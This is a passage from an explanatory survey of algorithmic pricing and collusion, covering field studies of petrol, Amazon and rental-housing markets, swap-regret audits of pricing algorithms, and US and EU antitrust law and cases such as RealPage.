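The high prices here fairly clearly come from the tool's design. Its designers, rather than a learning program, worked out that a temporary increase could lead rivals to charge more. A seller that resets its price gives up sales in the current round for higher prices later, so Foster and Vohra's theorem does not apply to such a seller.

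Evidence from Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, is also mixed. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi analysed more than two months of prices for about 2,800 popular products. Sellers using pricing algorithms sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the price of the most prominently displayed offer. They also benefited from one another's presence, which Wieting and Sapi consider consistent with collusion. However, sellers choose which products to price with algorithms. If they favour products with high margins, markets with several algorithmic sellers will tend to have high margins even if the algorithms did not raise prices.

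Algorithms can also coordinate in ways that help buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers whose programs set both prices and advertising bids. If the programs learn to bid less against each other, every seller's advertising costs fall, and some of the savings can reach buyers. In the study's Amazon data, algorithm use was less strongly associated with higher prices when products were harder for shoppers to compare.

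Ron Berman, one of the researchers, gives toothpaste as an example in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*. Shoppers compare electronics carefully but compare few brands of toothpaste, so advertising matters more for toothpaste. The researchers had to infer which sellers used algorithms from how their prices moved together. Prices can also move together because sellers face the same costs, so their evidence is weaker than a comparison of prices before and after adoption.

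### Rental housing

The most detailed price study, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), concerns American landlords. It combines rents and occupancy rates for 37,216 apartment buildings between 2005 and 2019 with a hand-collected record of which management companies used pricing software. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used it. Until 2017, nearly all the buildings using software had either RealPage's YieldStar or a rival called LRO. RealPage then bought LRO and later became the target of lawsuits over its software.

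The researchers first compared adopters' buildings with similar ones in the same city. During the 2008–2010 recession, adopters charged lower rents and filled more apartments than other landlords. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Coordination cannot explain the lower rents, so the software must have helped landlords respond to demand.

A second comparison suggests that the software had another effect. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same product, adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy, whereas stronger demand would have raised both. The share of buildings that used the other product had no significant effect, which points to a cause shared by users of the same product. But higher costs could also raise rents and reduce occupancy, so Calder-Wang and Kim ran a more formal test of how landlords set prices.

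1. They estimated how renters in ten cities respond to prices. When one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its renters. When all the buildings in the data do so, they lose only about 1.3%, because renters can no longer avoid the increase by moving from one of these buildings to another.
2. They calculated the markup that would be most profitable for each landlord alone, and the markup that would maximise the joint profit of all users of the same software.
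3. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of a building's costs.
4. They checked which estimates behave like real costs. For example, a building's costs should not depend on whether its competitors happen to be similar in age and size. If they appear to, the assumed markup is probably wrong.

Between 2009 and 2017, joint profit maximisation fitted better than competition among LRO users (test statistic 2.67) and among RealPage users (2.93), where values above 1.96 are significant. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the merger, the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition. The merger had no detectable effect on rents, perhaps because RealPage kept the two products separate.

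In 2019, joint pricing added an estimated $25 a month to the average adopter's rent, or 1.7% of the sample's average rent of $1,431. Across 4.2 million apartments, this is about $1.25 billion a year, although the paper reports a total of $1.5 billion. The researchers' conference slides give a higher estimate of $53 a month, based on the assumption that RealPage coordinates the users of both products.

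Both figures leave out how the software changes landlords' responses to demand, so neither measures its total effect on rents. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimated only the cost of coordination. In a recession, the software could lower rents overall even while it helped landlords coordinate.

A PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offers a reason why the estimate is small. Apartment buildings are usually almost full, so if one landlord raises its rent, its neighbours have little room for the renters who leave. Landlords therefore have less to gain from coordinating than sellers with plenty of spare capacity. Capacity limits also allow high prices without coordination, as in the earlier example of two sellers who can each serve only 60 of 100 customers.

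### What could explain the landlords' markups

Calder-Wang and Kim's test detects a pattern in prices but not its cause. Landlords' programs may have learned to collude, or the software may have maximised joint profit by design. Harrington argues that a vendor should prefer to recommend competitive prices, since high ones could put off new customers. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that higher profits might also help a vendor keep existing customers.

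The software could also have made a statistical mistake. Suppose it uses data from periods when many buildings raised their rents together to estimate how renters respond to prices. Few renters will have left in those periods, so the software may wrongly predict that a single building could raise its rent without losing many. Every landlord would then overprice, even if the software were set to maximise each landlord's own profit. More accurate demand forecasts would lower rents in this case, but they would not end deliberate joint pricing.

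The effects of pooled data are harder to separate from those of coordination, because a vendor that knows more about demand may recommend higher rents for competitive reasons. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, addresses this with Bayes correlated equilibrium, an extension of correlated equilibrium in which the umpire's recommendations can also carry information about demand or costs. Each seller still finds its recommendation the most profitable choice in the current round. The researchers work out which costs could make the observed rents consistent with at least one such equilibrium.

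This allows for every way a vendor might share information with landlords who care only about current profit. If the required costs are implausible, the landlords must be giving up current profit, for instance because they fear punishment. If the costs are plausible, information sharing may be enough to explain the rents. The method therefore lets researchers test whether sellers are calibrated or patient without seeing the algorithms.

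### Missing forecasts

None of these price studies observed the software's predictions, which would help distinguish between three kinds of seller that could charge the same high price. The first forecasts its rivals correctly and charges the best price for the current round, which is high because costs in the market are higher than researchers think. The second also forecasts correctly but keeps its price high to avoid a price war. The third wrongly believes that a lower price would attract few customers. Foster and Vohra's theorem applies only to the first. Better information would lower the third seller's price but leave the second's unchanged.

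Researchers could tell these sellers apart if they had records of the software's forecasts. They could check whether rivals cut their prices as often as the software predicted, and then whether the seller chose the most profitable price given those predictions. To tell whether a seller that chose a different price was patient or mistaken, they would also need the software's estimates of how rivals would react to a price cut.

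Estimating regret from sales data is a partial substitute, but high prices can involve very little regret. With the price sensitivity that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated, a landlord who charges $25 too much on a rent of $1,431 loses only about 0.1% of its profit. A loss that small would be hard for the landlord to notice or for a researcher to detect in noisy data. Across millions of apartments, the overcharge still costs renters more than a billion dollars a year.

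### Comparison with simulations

The number of competitors matters in both the field studies and the simulations. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) connects the margin increase in German duopolies with the high prices that learning programs reach in simulations. On Amazon, resetting worked in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profits fell as the number of sellers rose, but were still well above the competitive level with four sellers.

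Learning times do not match nearly as well. A petrol station that changes its price ten times a day sets about 3,650 prices a year, so it would take more than 230 years to complete the 850,000 rounds that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed on average. The German stations can't have learned to collude the way those programs did, starting from random prices and using only their own experience. A vendor could gather millions of observations a year by combining data from a thousand stations, or train its programs before selling them. Either would make a one-year delay more plausible, but the stations would no longer be learning independently.

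The price increases also appear smaller than in simulations. In the baseline logit market, a 28% increase in the competitive margin would raise the price from 1.473 to about 1.61, for a profit gain of roughly 45%, compared with 85% for Calvano and colleagues' programs. This comparison assumes that the German stations charged competitive prices before adopting the software. If their prices were already higher, the profit gain after adoption would be higher too.

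Simulations measure prices against a known competitive level, while field studies usually measure them against what sellers charged before. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Amazon sellers who rarely checked their prices may have been charging too much, so a repricing tool could lower their prices by 10% and still leave them above the competitive level. Landlords who set low rents to keep their buildings full may have been charging too little, and software that corrected this would raise rents without collusion.

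## Auditing for collusion and the law on shared information

Outside researchers usually lack evidence about what other prices would have earned, but a regulator could require sellers to collect it. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit in which each seller must show from its own records that its swap regret is low. American lawmakers have mostly chosen instead to restrict how competitors share data and algorithms.

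### How the audit works

For every round, the auditor receives the probability the seller's program assigned to each price, the price it posted, and how much it sold. The auditor does not need the source code, the rivals' prices or the demand curve.

An auditor can use the probabilities to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it did not post. Suppose a program charges $10 with probability 95% and $9 with probability 5%. Over 10,000 rounds it charges $9 about 500 times and sells 300 units in those rounds. The auditor counts each of those sales 20 times, because the program had a one-in-20 chance of charging $9, and estimates that it would have sold 6,000 units by charging $9 throughout. Because the program chose those rounds at random, the estimate is right on average, even if demand changes over time.

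Write $\pi^t(p)$ for the probability of price $p$ in round $t$, $\hat x^t(p)$ for the estimated sales at that price, and $c$ for the seller's unit cost. The estimated swap regret is

$$\hat R(c)=\sum_p\max_q\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\pi^t(p)\big[(q-c)\,\hat x^t(q)-(p-c)\,\hat x^t(p)\big].$$

The auditor usually knows only a plausible range for the seller's cost, so it gives the seller the benefit of the doubt and uses the cost in that range that makes the estimated regret lowest.

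An audit of external regret would be easier to pass, but it would miss some collusion by sellers with private information. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 1 earns about 0.178 a round, and no fixed price would earn it more than about 0.177, so it has no external regret. But it does have swap regret, because it would have earned about 0.019 more by charging 0.52 whenever it charged 0.66.

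The problem can arise without private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* constructs a market with none, in which one seller steers the other, a mean-based learner, to high prices for a constant fraction of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, and the external regret of both goes to zero.

### How much data it takes

With $k$ prices, a highest price of $\bar p$ and a probability of at least $\underline\pi$ for every price, Hartline and colleagues prove that

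$$T=2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac1{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2$$

rounds are enough to pass a seller whose regret is at most $r$, and to fail one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost, each with probability $1-\alpha$.

Suppose a seller has ten prices up to $1 and chooses each at least 0.25% of the time. For a target regret of 5 cents and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 107 billion rounds, which would take more than 3,000 years if the seller repriced every second. The number is this large partly because the proof is cautious, but also because the rule for passing adds a margin of error that shrinks at the same slow rate. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need at least about 27 billion rounds to pass.

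A target of 5% of the highest price is also too loose for some markets. In the baseline logit market with prices up to 2, the target would be 0.10. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price have a swap regret of only about 0.07 each, so they would pass the audit. To be confident of catching two sellers that both charge 1.70, the auditor would need a target of about 0.0085 and roughly 140 times as much data.

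*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the audit needs a lot of data and suggests using it in online markets with very frequent transactions. Finding a test that needs less data is an open problem. Until someone solves it, a regulator could use estimated regret to choose which sellers to investigate, but could rarely certify a seller as competitive.

### Prices the seller never tries

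The original audit requires a program to try every price occasionally. Many sellers would not want to, for instance because they prefer $2.99 to $3.00. The 2025 refinement drops this requirement and tests pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest swap regret consistent with the seller's data. The refined audit assumes that a price the seller never charges would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller does charge. If the seller charges no lower price, the audit assumes every buyer would have bought.

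Consider a seller with a cost of $5 that charges only $8 and $10. It sells to 60% of potential buyers at $8 and 40% at $10, so it earns an average of $1.80 or $2.00 per potential buyer. The auditor assumes that 60% would also have bought at $9, for a profit of $2.40, so the seller appears to have substantial regret. If the seller occasionally tries $9 and finds that only 50% buy, the apparent gain over $10 disappears. The assumption matters little for a seller that charges $2.99 and never $3.00, because it adds at most a cent per sale to the seller's apparent regret.

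These assumptions put the burden of proof on the seller. A seller that has only charged a single high price can't pass the audit by pointing out that nobody knows what a lower price would have earned. The paper proves that any audit that reliably fails sellers with high regret must be at least this strict when data are missing. It also shows that the auditor can use the frequencies of a program's posted prices in place of its stated probabilities, provided the program changes its behaviour slowly.

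The refinement lets more sellers take the audit but barely changes the formula for the number of rounds. The smallest probability $\underline\pi$ is now taken over only the prices that a seller uses.

### What a pass means

If every seller passes the audit and their swap regret goes to zero, prices become competitive in Bertrand competition and the baseline logit market. But in the hold-or-discount game, two shops that never discount in the same week can both pass.

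Unknown costs are a second reason for caution. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* simulates two Q-learning sellers in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. After a million rounds, they most often charge 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret is about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.006, an auditor who knows the cost would catch the seller, but one who considers 0.3 plausible would not. The estimate is lower at 0.3 because a price of 0.60 is the best response to a rival's 0.65 for a seller whose cost is about 0.26.

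The paper combines two approaches from American antitrust law. Failing the audit would be illegal in itself, as price-fixing is under the per se rule. Deciding which costs are plausible would require investigating the particular market, as under the rule of reason. Regulators could also require pricing vendors to record the costs their clients enter.

Prices can stay far above cost if only one seller passes the audit. As an earlier section explained, a rival can keep them there by committing to high random prices, even against a seller with no swap regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* argues that this rival would fail the audit. That is true in the Bertrand example whatever cost the auditor assumes, because the rival's regret is at least about 0.25 a round at any cost between 0 and 1.

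The answer is weaker for the logit market, where a seller that always charges 1.63 to get its rival to charge more looks like a competitive seller with a cost of about 1.23. If the auditor cannot rule out that cost, both sellers can pass the audit, provided the first tries other prices often enough to be audited. Auditing everyone is therefore necessary, but it does not guarantee low prices unless the auditor also has good information about costs.

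### Learning creates valuable information

When a learner has no swap regret, its own changes of action can carry useful information about what others are doing. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, ask whether such learners can avoid this. They call a correlated equilibrium information-value-free if every player has some fixed action that would earn at least as much as following the umpire's recommendations:

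$$\mathbb E[u_i(a)]\le\max_{a_i^*}\mathbb E[u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})].$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is the other players' actions. Players reach such an equilibrium if their swap regret is not positive and their external regret is not negative. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, since a player learns nothing from a recommendation that is independent of the others' actions.

The hold-or-discount game shows that the value of information is different from harm to buyers, because the shops earn more under the arrangement with the less valuable recommendations. With the umpire's weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, each shop earns 5.25. A shop that always discounted against the same rival would also earn 5.25, so the recommendations have no value by this definition. With equal weights of 1/3, each shop earns 5 and the best fixed action earns 4.67, so the recommendations are worth 0.33.

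To see how learning creates valuable information, consider a player with three actions whose payoffs change halfway through $T$ rounds:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First half** | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Second half** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Over the whole game, action 1 would earn $-T/4$ and actions 2 and 3 would each earn 0, so the best fixed action earns 0. Suppose $T=1{,}000$ and a learner never has any swap regret. Real algorithms have small amounts, which we ignore here.

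1. In the first 500 rounds it must play action 1, because the payoffs might never change and any other action would then leave it with regret. It earns 250.
2. In the second half, suppose it plays action 1 another $s$ times. Its total from action 1 is $250-s$. If this fell below zero, it would have done better to replace action 1 with action 3, so $s$ is at most 250.
3. It cannot play action 3 in the second half, because action 2 would have earned 1 more each time. It therefore plays action 2 in the remaining $500-s$ rounds.
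4. Its total is $250-s+500-s=750-2s$, which is at least 250, or $T/4$.

The learner earns at least a quarter of a point more per round than any fixed action because it switched actions after the payoffs changed. It detected the change from payoffs alone.

In the full theorem, the change comes from a second learner, which has two actions with almost equal payoffs and drifts slowly from one to the other. Hartline and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights, follow the perturbed leader, online gradient ascent and their no-swap-regret versions all drift this way. For every length of play, there is a game in which a no-swap-regret learner and such an opponent stay a fixed distance from any information-value-free equilibrium.

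The theorem uses a different game for each length of play, because the payoff gap has to shrink for the drift to last. It therefore does not imply that learners in a given market produce valuable information forever. In the baseline logit market, two sellers with no swap regret approach the competitive price, where information about the rival's price is worth almost nothing. Hartline and colleagues accept that their worst-case game may not be representative. Changing demand is a more realistic source of valuable information. Nobody would want to ban a hotel from learning to charge more on busy nights, even though it earns more that way than it could at any fixed price.

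### How hard these equilibria are to find

The theorem leaves open whether a less gradual learner could reach an information-value-free equilibrium. Anagnostides and Zheng (2026) show in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* that no learner can do so efficiently in every large game. For $n$ players with a fixed number of actions each, any method that reliably finds even a rough approximation must, in the worst case, check a number of payoffs that grows exponentially with $n$, even if one central computer chooses for everybody. They also prove that the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in some games with many players, and in some two-player games with private information.

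Their proof uses games in which a player wants to match a number. Suppose a player chooses $x$ and earns $1-(x-y)^2$, where $y$ is the other player's number. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended $x$ must be close to the average $y$ that accompanies it. If the recommendations have no value, the player would do about as well by always choosing the overall average of $y$. These two conditions can both hold only if the recommendation hardly varies, so the players' choices are nearly independent and their averages give an approximate Nash equilibrium. Any fast method for finding information-value-free equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria quickly.

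These results have little bearing on a market of two shops with ten prices each, where a computer can easily find such an equilibrium. They matter more for markets with many sellers or many kinds of private information.

Anagnostides and Zheng also show that, if players only need a coarse correlated equilibrium, standard algorithms can find one in which information has no value. This weakens the case against restricting information. Follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms, a family that includes multiplicative weights, keep external regret from going far above or below zero. They are also mean-based, so they reach competitive prices in the standard markets described earlier. A rule against all valuable information would exclude learners that guarantee no swap regret against any opponent, but not every learner that reaches competitive prices. However, a strategic rival can exploit mean-based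 learners, so they are less protected from manipulation than learners with no swap regret.

### What the law targets

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, requires an agreement. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, gave a practical reason for not banning it when he asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. A swap-regret audit would require almost that, because it calculates regret with rivals' prices held fixed. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of a price war would fail the audit, although current law allows that conduct.

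The Justice Department sued RealPage, the rental software company, in August 2024 and added several large landlords as defendants in January 2025. Private plaintiffs allege that RealPage ran a price-fixing agreement. Harrington (2026) points out in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* that the department's case alleges an unlawful agreement to share information.

The settlement the department proposed in November 2025 mainly restricts how RealPage uses data. RealPage may not use competitors' non-public, competitively sensitive data when its software recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and may not use the models to estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

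California's AB 325, passed in 2025, regulates "common pricing algorithms", which two or more people use and which rely on competitor data, public or confidential, to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. Using such an algorithm is not an offence by itself. The law also makes antitrust complaints easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

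New York's S7882, also from 2025, goes further for housing. It covers software that collects rent data or similar information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats a landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations as party to an unlawful agreement, even if it never contacted another landlord.

The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a Senate bill introduced in January 2025, would ban pricing algorithms that use or train on competitors' non-public data. It would presume an agreement in some cases where competitors share sensitive data through an algorithm, and it would let enforcers demand information about how an algorithm works.

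| Measure | Main target |
|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Agreement |
| RealPage settlement | Shared data |
| California AB 325 | Agreement or coercion involving a common algorithm |
| New York S7882 | Common vendor that pools landlords' data |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (proposed) | Shared data |
| Swap-regret audit (proposed) | Outcomes |

Courts have reached different results in cases about vendors that competitors share. According to Harrington, by January 2026 courts had dismissed some of the hotel cases, while the apartment cases had survived motions to dismiss. In one hotel case, a Nevada judge found in 2024 that a vendor's use of all its customers' data for research did not suggest that customers could see each other's confidential information. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case in August 2025, reasoning that competitors' separate decisions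 to license the same software do not by themselves restrain trade.

European Union law also requires some form of coordination, but courts can infer it from communication through a shared platform. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a travel-booking system told agencies that it would cap their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency had taken part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message and did not distance itself from the practice.

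### Do these laws ban competitive learning?

Hartline and colleagues argue that rules against information exchange also prohibit the kind of learning that leads to competitive prices. They describe California's and New York's laws and the Justice Department's case as complete bans on algorithms, and the Senate bill as a ban on all communication between algorithms. These measures are much narrower. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* calls San Francisco's 2024 ordinance an outright ban, but the ordinance applies only to rental software that uses competitors' non-public data.

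The learner in the three-action example would break none of these rules. It receives only its own payoffs, and the valuable information arises from its own play. A landlord whose program raises the rent after its apartments fill quickly is also learning from its own results. RealPage's alleged conduct was different because landlords supplied confidential records that helped the software set their rivals' rents. A law can prohibit the use of such records without restricting what a firm learns from its own results, so the 2026 theorem is not an argument against most of these measures. It is a good argument against a vaguer rule that algorithms must act independently or must not produce correlated prices.

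The distinction is harder to apply when landlords share a vendor. If one company runs a separate learner for each of two landlords, the first landlord's vacancies are ordinary feedback for its own learner but a competitor's data for the second landlord's. New York's law could prohibit the company from training the second learner on those vacancies, even if both learners had low swap regret and charged competitive rents. In that case, the prohibition would make pricing less accurate but would not end competitive learning.

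### Regulating information or outcomes

Harrington doubts that sharing data with a vendor is good evidence of an agreement. Plaintiffs argue that no firm would hand over confidential data unless its competitors did the same. He replies that a firm can benefit from a vendor's skill even if none of its competitors subscribe, and that it is unlikely to learn much about their data from a recommended price. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025), he argues that existing law is inadequate, but that proposed remedies neglect the benefits of better pricing and may not prevent harm. Abbott argues more broadly in *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements* (2025) that lawsuits may discourage firms from using efficient software at all.

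A simple example supports Harrington's doubt about effectiveness. A vendor that knows the demand curve in the baseline logit market can recommend a price of 1.925 to both sellers without any confidential data. Limits on such data would not stop the vendor, but a rule against agreeing to follow its recommendations would.

Harrington proposes looking at how prices change as more competitors subscribe. In his model, subscribers' prices rise with the adoption rate if they have an agreement, and their average price stays the same if they don't. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents were higher where more buildings used the same product, which fits the first prediction. But software that reacts faster could also raise prices once several competitors have it, so the test works best alongside other evidence, such as an audit of the vendor's algorithm.

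Regulators still have reasons to focus on data. Courts can identify a transfer of confidential records more easily than an unreasonably high price. The RealPage complaint treats software as another channel for sharing sensitive information, which firms have no more right to do through software than in person. Harrington's own analysis gives another reason. A vendor that regularly receives its clients' prices can detect almost any departure from a collusive price and can threaten to withdraw its service. His model also predicts a higher markup when demand varies more, because a client that left would lose the vendor's help in responding to demand.

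Simulations give some support for limiting what algorithms can observe. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* found that when sellers update at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information their prices respond to. Niuniu Zhang suggests adding noise to shared market data, so that a program might receive $4.80 or $5.20 when a rival's price is $5. Too much noise would make prices erratic, so Zhang proposes setting the amount according to how much loss to firms and consumers is acceptable. Noise would do little to prevent collusion through a vendor that already knows the true prices, or between sellers who can check a rival's website.

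Audits and data rules fail in different markets. Data rules don't stop two independent Q-learning programs from using public prices to punish each other's price cuts, but an audit with enough data and a good estimate of costs would catch both programs. Audits are weaker for rental housing, because an overcharge of the size Calder-Wang and Kim estimated reduces a landlord's profit too little to detect with the number of leases a building signs. Stopping a vendor from pooling confidential data is at least feasible there.

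Hartline and colleagues suggest legal protection for algorithms that pass a statistical test. They would supplement these audits with closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that pool competitors' sensitive information. Their recommendations on confidential data are therefore closer to the Justice Department's position than their criticism of that position suggests.
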